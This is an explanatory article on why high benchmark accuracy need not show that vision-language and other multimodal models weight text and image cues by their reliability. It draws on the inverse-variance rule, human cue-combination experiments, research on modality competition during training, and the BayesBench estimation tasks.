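# Does High Benchmark Accuracy Show That a Model Combines Its Inputs Well?

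## Input cues, reliability and what a benchmark score records

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that answers from more than one kind of input, or modality. Common modalities are text, images, sound and video, and robots also use readings from other sensors. Much of the research concerns vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. A person can give such a model a photograph of a railway station and ask what time the clock shows. If the photograph has a caption that gives the time, the model has two sources for its answer, and how it should combine them depends on how reliable each one is.

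Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A high score shows that a model often gets the answer right, but it may not show that the model gives each input a sensible weight.

### How a vision-language model takes in an image

Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch's pixel values into a list of numbers called a vector. A neural network then adjusts each vector based on the others, so the vector for a patch of clock hand can also include information about the surrounding dial. The adjusted vectors are called visual tokens. The model also splits text into words or pieces of words and gives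 each one a vector. In the standard arrangement described in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), the language model processes image and text tokens in one stream and generates its answer one token at a time, using everything earlier in the stream.

The number of visual tokens limits how much detail a model can use from an image. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, one token covers 32 by 32 pixels, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026). A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels therefore becomes 300 tokens, and a clock face 64 pixels across may occupy as few as four. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different scheme, which limits each image to a maximum that ranges from 70 to 1,120 tokens. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and converts patches of 48 by 48 pixels to vectors with a single matrix multiplication.

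The standard design has no component dedicated to judging how reliable the image is compared with the text. The model is trained to predict the next text token, and that training determines how it balances the two modalities. Researchers can't infer this balance from the architecture, so they have to measure it experimentally.

### What a benchmark score averages over

A benchmark score is an average over questions that may require very different things. In *VQA* (2015), which introduced a widely used dataset for visual question answering, the best model scored 57.75% overall on one of the test sets. That figure combined 80.50% on yes/no questions, 36.77% on questions with a number for an answer and 43.08% on everything else. Including the image raised accuracy by about two points on the yes/no and number questions and 13 on the others, compared with a version of the model that received only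 the question. On questions that began "Is the", accuracy was slightly lower with the image (69.87%) than without it (70.76%).

Scoring answers as right or wrong also loses information. Suppose a clock-reading test accepts any answer within ten minutes of the correct time. A model that is always eight minutes off then gets the same score as one that is always exact. Similarly, a consistent bias towards the caption or the photograph does not affect the score unless it pushes an answer outside the ten-minute range.

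### Cues, reliability, weight and priors

The terms for describing such a lean come from the study of the human senses. A cue is a piece of input that carries information about the quantity or answer sought. For the station clock, the hands in the photograph are one cue and the time in the caption is another. Cues differ from modalities, since one photograph may hold several cues. The length of the shadows, for example, also gives information about the time of day.

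Both cues to the clock's time are fallible. Blur makes the hands hard to place, and the caption's writer may have rounded or misremembered the time. Reliability measures a cue's precision. Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, define it as one divided by the variance of the estimates an observer makes from the cue. Suppose a model's answers from the blurred photograph alone scatter around the true time with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The variance is 100, so the reliability is 0.01. If its answers from the caption alone scatter by 5 minutes, the variance is 25 and the reliability is 0.04, four times as high.

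These two figures come from unimodal conditions, in which the model receives only one modality. In the multimodal condition it receives both. A cue has a weight only in the multimodal condition, and that weight is how far the combined answer moves, relative to the change in the cue, when the other cues stay fixed. For example, if an experimenter changes the caption from ten past four to twenty past without changing the photograph, and the model's answer moves by eight minutes, the caption has a weight of 0.8. An observer who averages two cues with independent errors and no constant bias minimizes error by weighting them in proportion to their reliability, which here means 0.8 for the caption and 0.2 for the photograph.

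A prior is the weight a model gives each possible answer before it takes the current input into account. Watches in advertisements usually show about ten past ten, so a model trained on many such pictures might favour that time when the hands are hard to make out. This can be reasonable, because an answer should depend more on the prior when the cues are poor. With a sharp photograph, the prior should hardly matter.

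Averaging makes sense only when both cues plausibly concern the same thing. If a clock's hands clearly show a quarter to nine and the caption gives ten past four, the caption probably belongs to another photograph. The midpoint would be absurd, and the best answer is based on the hands alone.

### Reading a cue and weighting it

A model may get the clock question wrong because it fails to read the hands, whether from the blur, too few tokens, or a lack of skill with dials. Or it may read the time correctly but base its answer on something else.

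Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, found a case of the latter inside a model. They asked vision-language models which of two objects was closer to the camera. The lower object in an ordinary photograph is usually the nearer one, so the researchers rendered scenes in which the lower object was farther away. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly on 42.8% of these scenes, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal vectors for the two objects, and it recovered the true depth order on 99.0% of the scenes. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it to answer. But when the researchers strengthened the signal that the probe had found, accuracy rose to 71.4%, which suggests that depth had been influencing the answer too little. The same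 intervention raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%, so this explanation is less certain for that model.

Experimenters can also draw the distinction without examining the model's internals. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) measured how strongly each model favoured an answer when given only the image and when given only the text, then compared its answer when given both with the sum of that evidence. Under their definition, a model that follows a clear text over an image it cannot make out has not combined its inputs badly, but its perception is weak.

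A model that reads both cues adequately can still combine them badly, and three failures matter most here.

A model may ignore a useful cue, for example by repeating the caption when asked about the station clock, even though the photograph alone would have produced a decent answer. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report an extreme case in a robot policy, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy completed the instructed task in 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, but in 0% when the layout of the scene also identified a task and the researchers swapped the instruction for another.

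A model may give a poor cue too much weight, so that a nearly useless photograph shifts its answer even when the caption is exact. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) reports this in OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The model judged distances in a maze almost perfectly from text alone, but when it had both text and an image, the weaker image still influenced its answers.

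A model may also keep its weights fixed when the noise changes. A weight of 0.2 on the photograph may be right for moderate blur but too low for a sharp photograph and too high for a very blurred one. Psychologists treat reweighting, or adjusting the weights as the noise changes, as a separate criterion of good combination. In *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, experimenters made a visual cue more variable for half of the participants and less variable for the rest, then tested whether the weight on vision changed to match. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, people as a group gave less weight to binocular disparity, the depth cue from the difference between the two eyes' views, as soon as the experimenters added noise to it. A model may also reweight too little. Xie and Alanwar found that vision-language models shifted weight between image and text in the right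 direction, but with only 11 to 82% of the slope of an ideal observer, a calculated reference that combines the cues with the least possible error.

On a benchmark of photographs with correct captions, models with any of these faults could all score close to 100%. They come apart when an experimenter takes the caption away, or keeps it and moves the hands of the clock:

| The model | Photograph alone | Caption kept, clock hands moved |
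|---|---|---|
| cannot read the photograph | Poor answers | Answer hardly moves |
| ignores the photograph | Good answers | Answer does not move |
| gives a poor photograph too much weight | Poor answers | Answer moves too far |
| keeps its weights fixed | Good or poor, depending on the blur | Answer moves by the same share at every level of blur |

Basavaraj and Chandel gave four open models an image together with a correct document, and all four had accuracy between 92.5% and 94.2%. But the ratio of the weight on text to the weight on the image, which the researchers estimated from separate trials, ranged from 0.68 to 1.32 across the models.

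### What a test must contain

A test score can show how well a model combines its inputs only if a model that weights them wrongly scores lower than one that weights them correctly. Items on which text and image agree, and either alone would suffice, cannot separate the two models, because almost any weighting leads to the same answer. The test needs items on which different weights produce different answers, and scoring fine enough to detect the difference.

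The test also needs unimodal conditions, preferably on the same items. Without them, a low weight on the image could mean either that the model neglects a cue it reads well or that it sensibly discounts one it reads badly. The wording of the question must not give the answer away. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) paired each question with two similar images that called for different answers, so a model that relied on the question alone had to get one of them wrong. A test at one level of noise cannot expose fixed weights, because weights that happen to suit that level look the same as weights that adapt.

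A test can satisfy all of this and still have little power if the cues are badly matched. With errors of 5 minutes from the caption and 10 from the photograph, the best possible combination has an error of about 4.5 minutes. If heavier blur raises the photograph's error to 30 minutes, the best possible figure is 4.9, against 5 for the caption alone. Error alone then barely separates a model that combines the cues perfectly from one that ignores the photograph, a difficulty that Scheller and Nardini describe for experiments on people. Giving the photograph too much weight would still show up clearly. Scheller and Nardini also warn that a benefit must be measured against each observer's own better cue. When they simulated observers who did not combine cues, comparison with the cue that was better for the group as a whole could produce false positives up to 100% of the time. Pooling several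 models in a study carries the same risk if some of them read text better and others read images better.

### Origins and kinds of evidence

The practice of checking whether inputs are weighted by their reliability comes from sensory psychology, where Marc Ernst and Martin Banks reported in 2002 that people combine sight and touch nearly optimally. Doubts about benchmarks arose separately. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a model given only the questions scored 17.15%, against 19.43% for the best model with images. Goyal and colleagues warned that language patterns were giving "an inflated sense" of what models could do. The gap between scores with and without images is still an issue. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49 to 60% without the images and 57 to 94% with them. Ma and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in December 2025, when they gave language models the estimation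 tasks that psychologists give to people and concluded that high accuracy does not always imply optimal combination. Accuracy and efficient combination generally rose together across their nine models, so the claim rests on exceptions. The clearest exception, GPT-5 Mini, was also among the most accurate models in the study.

Different tests establish different things about how a model combines its inputs. Estimation experiments, in which text and image show the same quantity, measure reliability and weight, but the tasks are artificial. When text and image point to different answers, the model's choice shows which had more influence, but the unimodal results are needed to tell whether that input was more reliable. Withholding an input from an existing benchmark tests whether the score depended on that input, but doesn't measure the input's weight when both are present. In speech recognition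 from sound and lip movements, noise comes and goes naturally, so tests can show when a model fails to adapt its weights. Tests of robots and sensor systems with corrupted or missing inputs can show this too. Consistency scores and composite scores summarise some of this behaviour in a number that can be reported beside accuracy, but, like accuracy, they are averages and can hide differences between cases.

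## How a low error can coexist with wrong weights

The weights of 0.8 for the caption and 0.2 for the photograph in the clock example follow from a general rule. The algebra behind that rule also shows how much extra error other weights produce, and the extra error is small whenever the cues nearly agree. A model that weights its inputs badly can therefore score high on a benchmark of clean, matching inputs.

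### The best weight and the penalty for missing it

Suppose that two cues each give an estimate of the same quantity. Both are unbiased, which means that their errors average out to zero, and their errors are independent, so an error in one gives no information about the error in the other. The first cue has error variance a and the second has error variance b. A model gives the first cue a weight of w and the second cue the remaining 1 − w. The variance of the combined estimate is then

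w²a + (1 − w)²b.

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is 2wa − 2(1 − w)b, which is zero at the bottom of the U, where w = b/(a + b). This best weight is the inverse-variance rule: each cue counts in proportion to its reliability, 1/a or 1/b. Putting the best weight back into the formula gives the least possible variance, ab/(a + b), which is lower than either a or b. For any other weight the variance is

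ab/(a + b) + (w − best w)²(a + b).

The second term is the penalty for a wrong weight. In the clock example, with variances of 25 and 100, a model that weighted the two cues equally would miss the best weight by 0.3. The penalty would be 0.3² × 125, or 11.25, and the model's error would rise from 4.5 to 5.6 minutes.

The extra variance from a wrong weight is proportional to the square of the weight's distance from the optimum, so small errors in the weight add very little. It is also proportional to a + b, the sum of the two cues' variances, and both are small on clean test data. For any weight between 0 and 1, the combined variance cannot exceed that of the worse cue, so if the worse cue alone is good enough for a perfect score, every weight in that range gets a perfect score.

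The sum a + b is the average squared difference between the two cues' estimates. The combined estimate equals the second cue's estimate plus w times the difference between the cues, so the weight matters only to the extent that the cues differ. Noise makes them differ more, which increases the penalty for a wrong weight. Noise in one cue also changes the best weight. If a model had the right weights and keeps them fixed, its penalty grows both because its weights are now wrong and because the multiplier a + b is larger.

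### Two worked examples

If two cues are equally good, each with a variance of 1, the best weight for each is 0.5, which gives the combined estimate a variance of 0.5. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 add a penalty of 0.2² × 2 = 0.08, so the variance becomes 0.58. The error, which is the square root of the variance, rises from 0.707 to 0.762, so a weight that is 40% too high increases the error by only about 8%. With 100 test items, chance alone would make the measured error vary by about 7%, so a test of that size would probably not reveal the fault. The model would also still do better with both cues than with either one alone, which has an error of 1, so a researcher who checked only whether the second cue helps would find that it does.

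The second example has very unequal cues, with figures modelled on GPT-5 Mini's in the maze task. The normalised error is 0.01 from text alone and 0.2 from the image alone, on a scale where a model that always answers the middle of the range scores 1. The variances are 0.0001 and 0.04, so an ideal observer would give the image a weight of 0.0001/0.0401, or about 0.0025.

Now suppose the model gives the image a weight of 0.1. The variance of its answer is 0.9² × 0.0001 + 0.1² × 0.04 = 0.000481, so its error is 0.022. That is only about 2% of the error of always answering the middle, but more than twice the error the model would have made from the text alone. If blur raises the image error to 1 and the weight stays at 0.1, the combined error is about 0.10, ten times the lowest achievable error.

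The table keeps the text error at 0.01 and varies only the quality of the image:

| Image-only error | Best image weight | Least possible error | Error with the image weight fixed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

A weight of 0.1 is exactly right for the sharpest images.

Adding the worse of two cues lowers the error only if the model gives it less than twice its optimal weight. When the cues are equally good, this limit is 1, so any split between them helps. In the second example, where the image error is 0.2, the limit is about 0.005, so a model that gave the image just 1% of the weight would do slightly worse than with text alone.

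### Cues that agree on every item

Wrong weights add no error when the cues always agree. For example, a clock test might show the correct time in both the photograph and the caption on every item. If the model reads both without error, its combined answer is w times the correct time plus (1 − w) times the correct time, which is the correct time whatever w is. No analysis of the answers to this test, including their accuracy, can therefore identify the weights, even with more items of the same kind.

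Psychologists usually mention perfectly precise cues only to set them aside. Both *Cue Integration in Categorical Tasks*, a paper on speech perception, and *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories* start by noting that integrating such cues would be trivial, because they would all carry the same information. That is a reason to study noisy cues in perception experiments.

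When scoring is coarse, as in the clock test with a ten-minute tolerance, a model can weight imperfect cues wrongly and still have a low error rate. Suppose that answers from the photograph and from the caption each have errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The best combination reduces this to 1.4 minutes. But if the errors are normally distributed, a model that ignores the photograph still falls outside the accepted range less than once in a million answers.

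Ernst (2006) gives two reasons why redundant cues are useful. One cue can replace the other when the other is missing or degraded, and combining both can give a more reliable estimate than either alone. If every test item has two clean, sufficient cues, the test cannot measure whether a model gains the first benefit and can barely measure whether it gains the second.

### Correlated errors, biased cues and multiple-choice answers

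The inverse-variance rule assumes independent errors, but the caption's writer may have read the time from the same blurred photograph, so the two cues would tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the covariance of their errors is c, the best weight on the first cue is (b − c)/(a + b − 2c). For the clock, the best weight on the photograph falls from 0.2 to zero as the correlation between the errors rises from 0 to 0.5. At higher correlations the weight is negative, because the photograph is then more useful for estimating the caption's error than for estimating the time directly.

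A researcher who applied the simple rule to such cues could wrongly fault a model for ignoring a photograph. For this kind of reason, Ma and colleagues compare each model with two references. The first uses only the variances of the single-cue answers. The second calibrates the answers and then uses their covariance.

Bias causes a different problem, since reliability as defined here measures only scatter. Suppose a model always reads the photographed clock 8 minutes late, with a scatter of only 2 minutes, while the caption is unbiased with a scatter of 5. The inverse-variance rule gives the photograph a weight of 0.86, and the combined answer is off by about 7.1 minutes, worse than the caption alone. If nobody corrects the bias, the best weight on the photograph is 0.27, which reduces the error to 4.3 minutes. Subtracting the 8 minutes first would be better still.

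Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, split the error of a multimodal network into bias and variance and treat the two separately. They argue that no combination of positive weights can remove the bias, so training has to reduce it within each modality. This is true when both modalities err in the same direction, but positive weights can make the biases cancel when they err in opposite directions, so the argument is less general than the paper suggests.

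Correlation or bias in the cues changes the best weight but not the formula for the penalty, which is still the squared distance from the best weight multiplied by the average squared difference between the cues' estimates.

In a multiple-choice question, a model cannot average option A with option B, but it can combine the evidence for each. Suppose two options are equally likely beforehand. The image alone supports A with a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the text alone supports A with a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the cues are independent given the correct answer, the odds multiply to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. But a model that ignored one of the cues, or counted it three times, would still choose A and get the same score.

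If the text supports B instead, the correct combination favours B by 9 to 4. A model that overcounts the image picks A only if it gives the image's evidence (measured as the logarithm of the odds) more than about 1.6 times its proper influence. A model that overcounts the text picks B no matter how much it overcounts. A single conflicting item therefore shows only which side of a threshold the weights lie on. Estimating the weights more precisely requires many items with different strengths of evidence.

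### Human observers and the inverse-variance rule

A 2002 experiment by Ernst and Banks made the inverse-variance rule a standard for perception. Four observers judged the height of a horizontal ridge that averaged 55 mm. They saw the ridge through stereo glasses as a pattern of dots in depth and felt it between thumb and index finger through two devices that pushed back like a solid object. On each trial they compared two ridges, one after the other, and chose the taller. Ernst and Banks made vision less reliable by shifting the dots randomly in depth, with four levels of noise.

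They first tested how well observers could judge the ridge's height with each sense alone. The smallest difference that observers could reliably detect was about 8.5% of the height by touch. By sight, it rose from 4% without noise to 20% at the highest noise level. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation of the observers' estimates, so they can be used to predict the weight on vision without fitting any parameters. The predicted weight falls from about 0.82 without noise to about 0.15 at the highest level.

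To measure the weights that observers used, Ernst and Banks presented ridges whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm, and found which ridge with equal seen and felt heights seemed just as tall. None of the observers noticed the conflicts. If the seen height is 58 mm and the felt height is 52 mm, a match at 56.9 mm implies a weight of about 0.82 on vision. The measured weights were close to the predicted ones at every noise level. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have set their weights within the one second that each ridge appeared.

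The observers' precision with both senses also matched the prediction, but this is weaker evidence than the weights revealed by the mismatched heights. At the highest noise level, the predicted threshold with both senses is about 7.8%, close to the 8.5% for touch alone.

Later experiments gave more mixed results. *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation* (Meijer, Veselič and colleagues, 2019) reports a preregistered replication in which 36 people located sights and sounds. When they had both senses, the variance of their judgements fell by as much as the rule predicts, yet they gave vision significantly more weight than the rule allows. People can therefore also reach a nearly optimal error with the wrong weights. The paper's simulations attribute this mismatch to a difference in sensitivity, and the penalty formula predicts the same,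 because variance changes little around the best weight.

Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019), in *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, also found a smaller gain in precision than the rule predicts when people judged rate and location from sight and sound. They point out that a slight improvement doesn't require averaging, because a person who bases a decision on two separate estimates has an advantage over a person with one. *Temporal causal inference with stochastic audiovisual sequences* treats a threshold between the best single cue and the optimum as a sign of integration with poor weights, but Arnold and colleagues' point suggests that this isn't the only possible reading.

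Some apparent failures to combine cues well may be reasonable behaviour under other conditions. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, people used vision and their sense of balance to judge the direction in which they were moving, and could answer whenever they liked. No subject was significantly more precise with both senses than with the better one. When the visual motion was clearest, all but one were significantly less precise with both senses than with vision alone. Experiments that fixed the viewing time had found the predicted benefit of using both, so a score for precision alone can mislead when observers are free to trade precision for speed. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* adds that a departure from the rule can still be optimal when the noise in the cues is not normally distributed. The ideal observer is therefore a more reliable standard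 for models than people are, provided that its assumptions fit the task.

### Cues that come from different sources

Ernst and Banks kept the conflicts between the senses below 11% of the ridge's height, and suggested that observers might discount one sense if the conflict were larger. In the clock example, the difference between a photograph and its own caption should scatter by about 11 minutes, so a gap of 15 minutes is unremarkable. The mismatched caption described earlier was off by more than four and a half hours, over 24 times the expected scatter.

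In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) built an ideal observer that allows for the possibility that a sight and a sound have separate sources. It first computes the probability that they share a source, given how far apart they seem and how often such pairs share one. It then makes two estimates of the sound's location, one that combines both cues by the inverse-variance rule and one that uses the sound alone. The final estimate is an average of the two, with the first weighted by the probability of a common source and the second by the probability of separate sources.

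The researchers tested this on 19 people, who saw brief flashes and heard brief bursts of noise at five positions spread over 20 degrees. On each trial they reported the positions of the flash and the sound. The fitted scatter was about 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 for hearing. If people always merged the two cues, vision would have a weight of about 0.95, and the flash would pull the reported position of the sound almost all the way to its own. The actual pull was much weaker, and it shrank as the flash and the sound moved apart. The model with uncertain sources explained 97% of the variance in the responses. A model that always merged the cues explained only 56% of the variance in the pull of vision on hearing.

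*Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review from February 2026, reports that people often integrate cues partially at intermediate distances and separate them fully only when the cues are far apart. Such an observer has no single weight on vision, because the weight depends on how much the cues conflict. Körding and colleagues conclude that linear weights alone cannot fully describe how such an observer combines cues. When testing a model, a low weight on the image may therefore be sensible if text and image conflict sharply, and it does not show that the image has a low weight when they nearly agree.

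Sorting trials by whether the observer noticed the conflict can also mislead. In a second data set, people who judged that the flash and sound had separate sources placed the sound farther from the flash than it really was. The ideal observer shows the same pattern, even though vision isn't pushing its estimates away from the flash. When a flash is 5 degrees to the right of a sound, random error sometimes makes the sound seem to come from near the flash, and the observer then infers one source. This leaves the trials in which the error went left, away from the flash, among those judged to have separate sources. A researcher who analysed only the answers in which a model mentioned a conflict could get a negative weight for the same reason.

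### Why training can leave a modality unlearned

Training may not find good weights without help, even though it reduces a model's error. It changes a weight at a speed that depends on how much the change would reduce the error. According to the penalty formula, a wrong weight adds little error when the cues rarely differ in the training data, so training corrects it slowly.

Giving a video classifier more inputs can make it less accurate. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in the Kinetics data set. They used late fusion, which encodes each modality separately and combines the results shortly before the answer. A network given only video frames reached 72.6% accuracy. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture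 moves, lowered it to 70.0%. The larger networks could have matched the smaller one by ignoring the extra inputs, but training did not find that solution.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, in which a network learns patterns that hold in the training data but not in new data. The network trained on sound and video had a lower training error than the video-only network but a higher error on new clips. Sound overfitted fastest and video slowest, so no single training schedule suited both. The researchers added a separate training signal for each modality to the shared one, and weighted each signal by how much it improved performance on new data, divided by the square of how much it overfitted. They compare this to the inverse-variance rule, with overfitting in place of variance. Accuracy with sound and video rose to 75.8%, which shows that the sound contained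 useful information.

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically how a network can fail to learn a modality. In the paper's data, each class has a characteristic feature in each of two modalities. Either modality is enough to identify the class in most examples, but in a small fraction of examples a given modality has too weak a signal. The network encodes each modality with one layer and adds the results. Its weights start at small random values and are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

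Under these assumptions, a network trained on one modality and a jointly trained network both get every training example right. The single-modality network fails on new examples mostly where its modality is insufficient. In the jointly trained network, each modality has a real chance of losing the competition. If it loses, its encoder, tested alone, is wrong on at least 1/K of new examples, where K is the number of classes. The paper compares this to random guessing, but guessing among many classes would be wrong far more often, so the proven bound is weaker than the comparison suggests.

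The competition starts from chance differences. At first, each encoder responds slightly to the feature it needs to learn, and stronger responses grow faster. Suppose each response grows at a rate proportional to its square, and the two start at 0.010 and 0.009. When the larger response reaches 1, the other is only about 0.08, so the gap has grown from 11% to about twelvefold. The stronger encoder then fits the training examples, which shrinks the remaining error and leaves the other encoder little to learn from. A modality with a stronger signal is more likely to win, but the weaker one can also win, and the winner can differ between classes.

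The network's error is then roughly the average of the two single-modality errors, weighted by each modality's chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that one modality is insufficient in 2% of examples and the other in 10%, and that they win 70% and 30% of the time. The joint network would be wrong about 4.4% of the time, so its accuracy would be above 95%, but the better modality alone would reach 98%. If these insufficiencies were independent, both modalities would fail together on only 0.2% of examples.

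Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real task, classifying items from images and text. After joint training, the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", that a network trained on images alone could partly recognise.

The proof covers small late-fusion networks trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues exclude vision-language models built on pretrained encoders, and suggest that pretraining works well partly because it gives every modality good features beforehand. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) develops this idea into a theory of how the encoders' state before fusion affects the later competition, but it too relies on a simplified model of the data. In linear networks, fusing the modalities at a deeper layer also lengthens the period when the network learns from only one of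 them, and the resulting bias can be permanent if the network has more parameters than it needs.

Two other papers describe related mechanisms that don't depend on a lucky start. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives one for a network that adds up evidence from text and images. The signal that trains the image encoder is proportional to the remaining error, so once the cleaner text has removed most of that error, the image encoder stops improving even if it is still poor. In that derivation, the gap in signal quality determines which modality the network comes to rely on. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) shows that the modality a network learns first need not be the one that would reduce its error most. It demonstrates this on artificial data built to meet the conditions for the effect, so it doesn't show that the effect is common.

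The problem also occurs in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *RollingQ* (2025) tracked training on two datasets of videos with sound and found that the audio encoder's gradient grew midway through training as the network's attention concentrated on sound, and the visual encoder's gradient never overtook it. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces one cause to the part of the network that joins the modalities. Single units there come to respond to features of both modalities, and noise from one can mask useful information from the other. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) describes the imbalance as structural, because all the encoders learn from one shared measure of error.

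A common remedy is to slow down the dominant modality or speed up the other until they learn equally. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) argues that such adjustments cannot fully correct the bias, and warns that a model that relies on one modality becomes sensitive to noise in it. Wei and colleagues object to the goal of equal learning. On CREMA-D, a data set for recognising emotions from voices and faces, sound was already the stronger modality, yet multiplying its gradient by five improved the network's performance. By their derivation, equal reliance is best only when the modalities have equal variance.

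That objection is sound, but it takes each encoder's variance as given. An encoder that lost the competition makes noisy predictions, so the inverse-variance rule assigns it a low weight, and that weight would seem appropriate in a test of the finished model. The fault is in what the encoder failed to learn, and to detect it, a researcher has to compare the encoder with a network trained on that modality alone, as Huang and colleagues did with their images.

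## Estimation experiments in which text and image show the same quantity

To apply the penalty formula to a real model, a researcher needs the model's error from text alone, from the image alone and from both together. Ma and colleagues measured all three with BayesBench, a set of tests they released in December 2025. The text and image always show the same quantity. Each answer is a number, so the tests record how far off it is.

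### Four tasks and nine models

BayesBench adapts four tasks from experiments on human perception:

- **Marker location:** the model estimates where a red marker lies on a line, as a number from 0 to 1.
- **Line ratio:** the model sees two lines and estimates the length of the shorter one divided by that of the longer one.
- **Maze distance:** the model sees a path that never crosses itself and estimates the straight-line distance from its start to its end.
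- **Duration:** the model reads part of a meeting transcript and estimates how long the conversation lasted.

The duration task uses only text, so it can't show how a model combines inputs. The other three tasks each have a text version, an image version and a combined version. In the marker and line tasks, the text version is a drawing made of keyboard characters, so a model could in principle find the answer by counting. In the maze task, the text version is a written description of the path.

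Each task has three sessions, with short, medium and long values. The models keep no memory between requests, so every request includes earlier trials from the session and the model's answers to them. The ranges overlap, so a value near the top of one session can be near the bottom of the next. People who judge a series of lengths tend to shift their answers towards the middle of the lengths they have seen. The overlap makes it possible to test whether models do the same, and Llama-4 Maverick did on line ratios.

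The nine models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, Mistral 24B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Phi 4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B. All are old as of December 2026. The researchers told the models to reply with only a number and turned off built-in reasoning where they could. They could not turn it off in GPT-5 Mini, so they used its lowest reasoning setting.

Human volunteers did the tasks on a website, using a phone or computer. The paper doesn't report how many took part and uses their results only as a reference point. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had errors similar to or lower than the volunteers'.

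### Normalised error and efficiency

The tasks use different scales, so BayesBench divides a model's root-mean-square error by the error of always answering the middle of the range. This gives the normalised error (NRMSE) used in the earlier maze example. If the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 units, always answering 50 gives an error of about 29 units. A normalised error of 0.2 then means a typical error of about 6 units, and 0.01 means about 0.3 units.

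Efficiency is the error of a reference combiner divided by the model's error when it is given both inputs. The reference combiner is a formula that merges the model's text-only and image-only answers to the same question. For example, if the merged answers have an error of 0.10 and the model's answers from both inputs have an error of 0.125, the efficiency is 0.8. An efficiency above 1 means the model did better than the formula.

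Ma and colleagues use two references. The simpler one applies the inverse-variance rule without access to the true values. The other, which they call an oracle, uses the true values to correct each modality's answers for a constant offset and for a stretched or compressed scale before weighting them. For example, if a model overestimates every distance in an image by 10%, the oracle corrects the error before combining the answers.

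The oracle is a demanding standard because the model never learns which of its answers were wrong. A model with the right weights can still have an efficiency below 1 if it is badly calibrated.

Both references also have an advantage unrelated to weights. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output partly random. A formula that averages two separate answers cancels some of this randomness, but the model's single combined answer contains all of it. Suppose a model reads both cues perfectly and then adds random error of the same size to every answer. The average of its two single-cue answers has only 0.71 times the error of one answer, so the model's efficiency is 0.71 even though its weights are fine. This advantage is smaller when one cue is much better than the other, because the formula then uses almost only one answer.

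### GPT-5 Mini on the maze task

Most models did better from text than from images, except on the maze, where the path descriptions were long and complicated. GPT-5 Mini was an outlier. Its normalised image error on the maze was the lowest of any model at 0.2, but its text error was only 0.01 (the values in the earlier worked example), so an ideal observer would almost ignore the image. GPT-5 Mini's combined results did not match this prediction, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the image was still affecting its answers. They rate its efficiency as poor.

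GPT-5 Mini relied too much on the weak image. The paper's abstract describes this as a failure to integrate visual cues efficiently, which a reader could misread as saying that the model used the image too little.

This doesn't show that GPT-5 Mini chooses weights less well than the other models. None of the others had such accurate text answers on the maze, so the same mistake would have lowered their efficiency much less. For a model with an error of 0.4 from text and 0.3 from the image, the best weight on the image is 0.64. If the model misses that weight by 0.1, its error rises from 0.240 to 0.245 and its efficiency is 0.98. If GPT-5 Mini misses its best weight by about the same amount and gives the image a weight of 0.1, its efficiency is only 0.46. The maze task therefore tested only one of the nine models on how well it discounts an image when its answers from the image are far less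 accurate than its answers from text.

The ratio also makes a small absolute error look large. In the earlier worked example, an image weight of 0.1 raised the error from 0.010 to 0.022, which is about a third of a unit on a range of 100 units. A model with an error of 0.40 against a reference of 0.36 has an efficiency of 0.9, even though its error is more than one unit above the reference. Rounding also affects the ratio. A text error reported as 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so if the combined error is 0.022, the efficiency could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.68.

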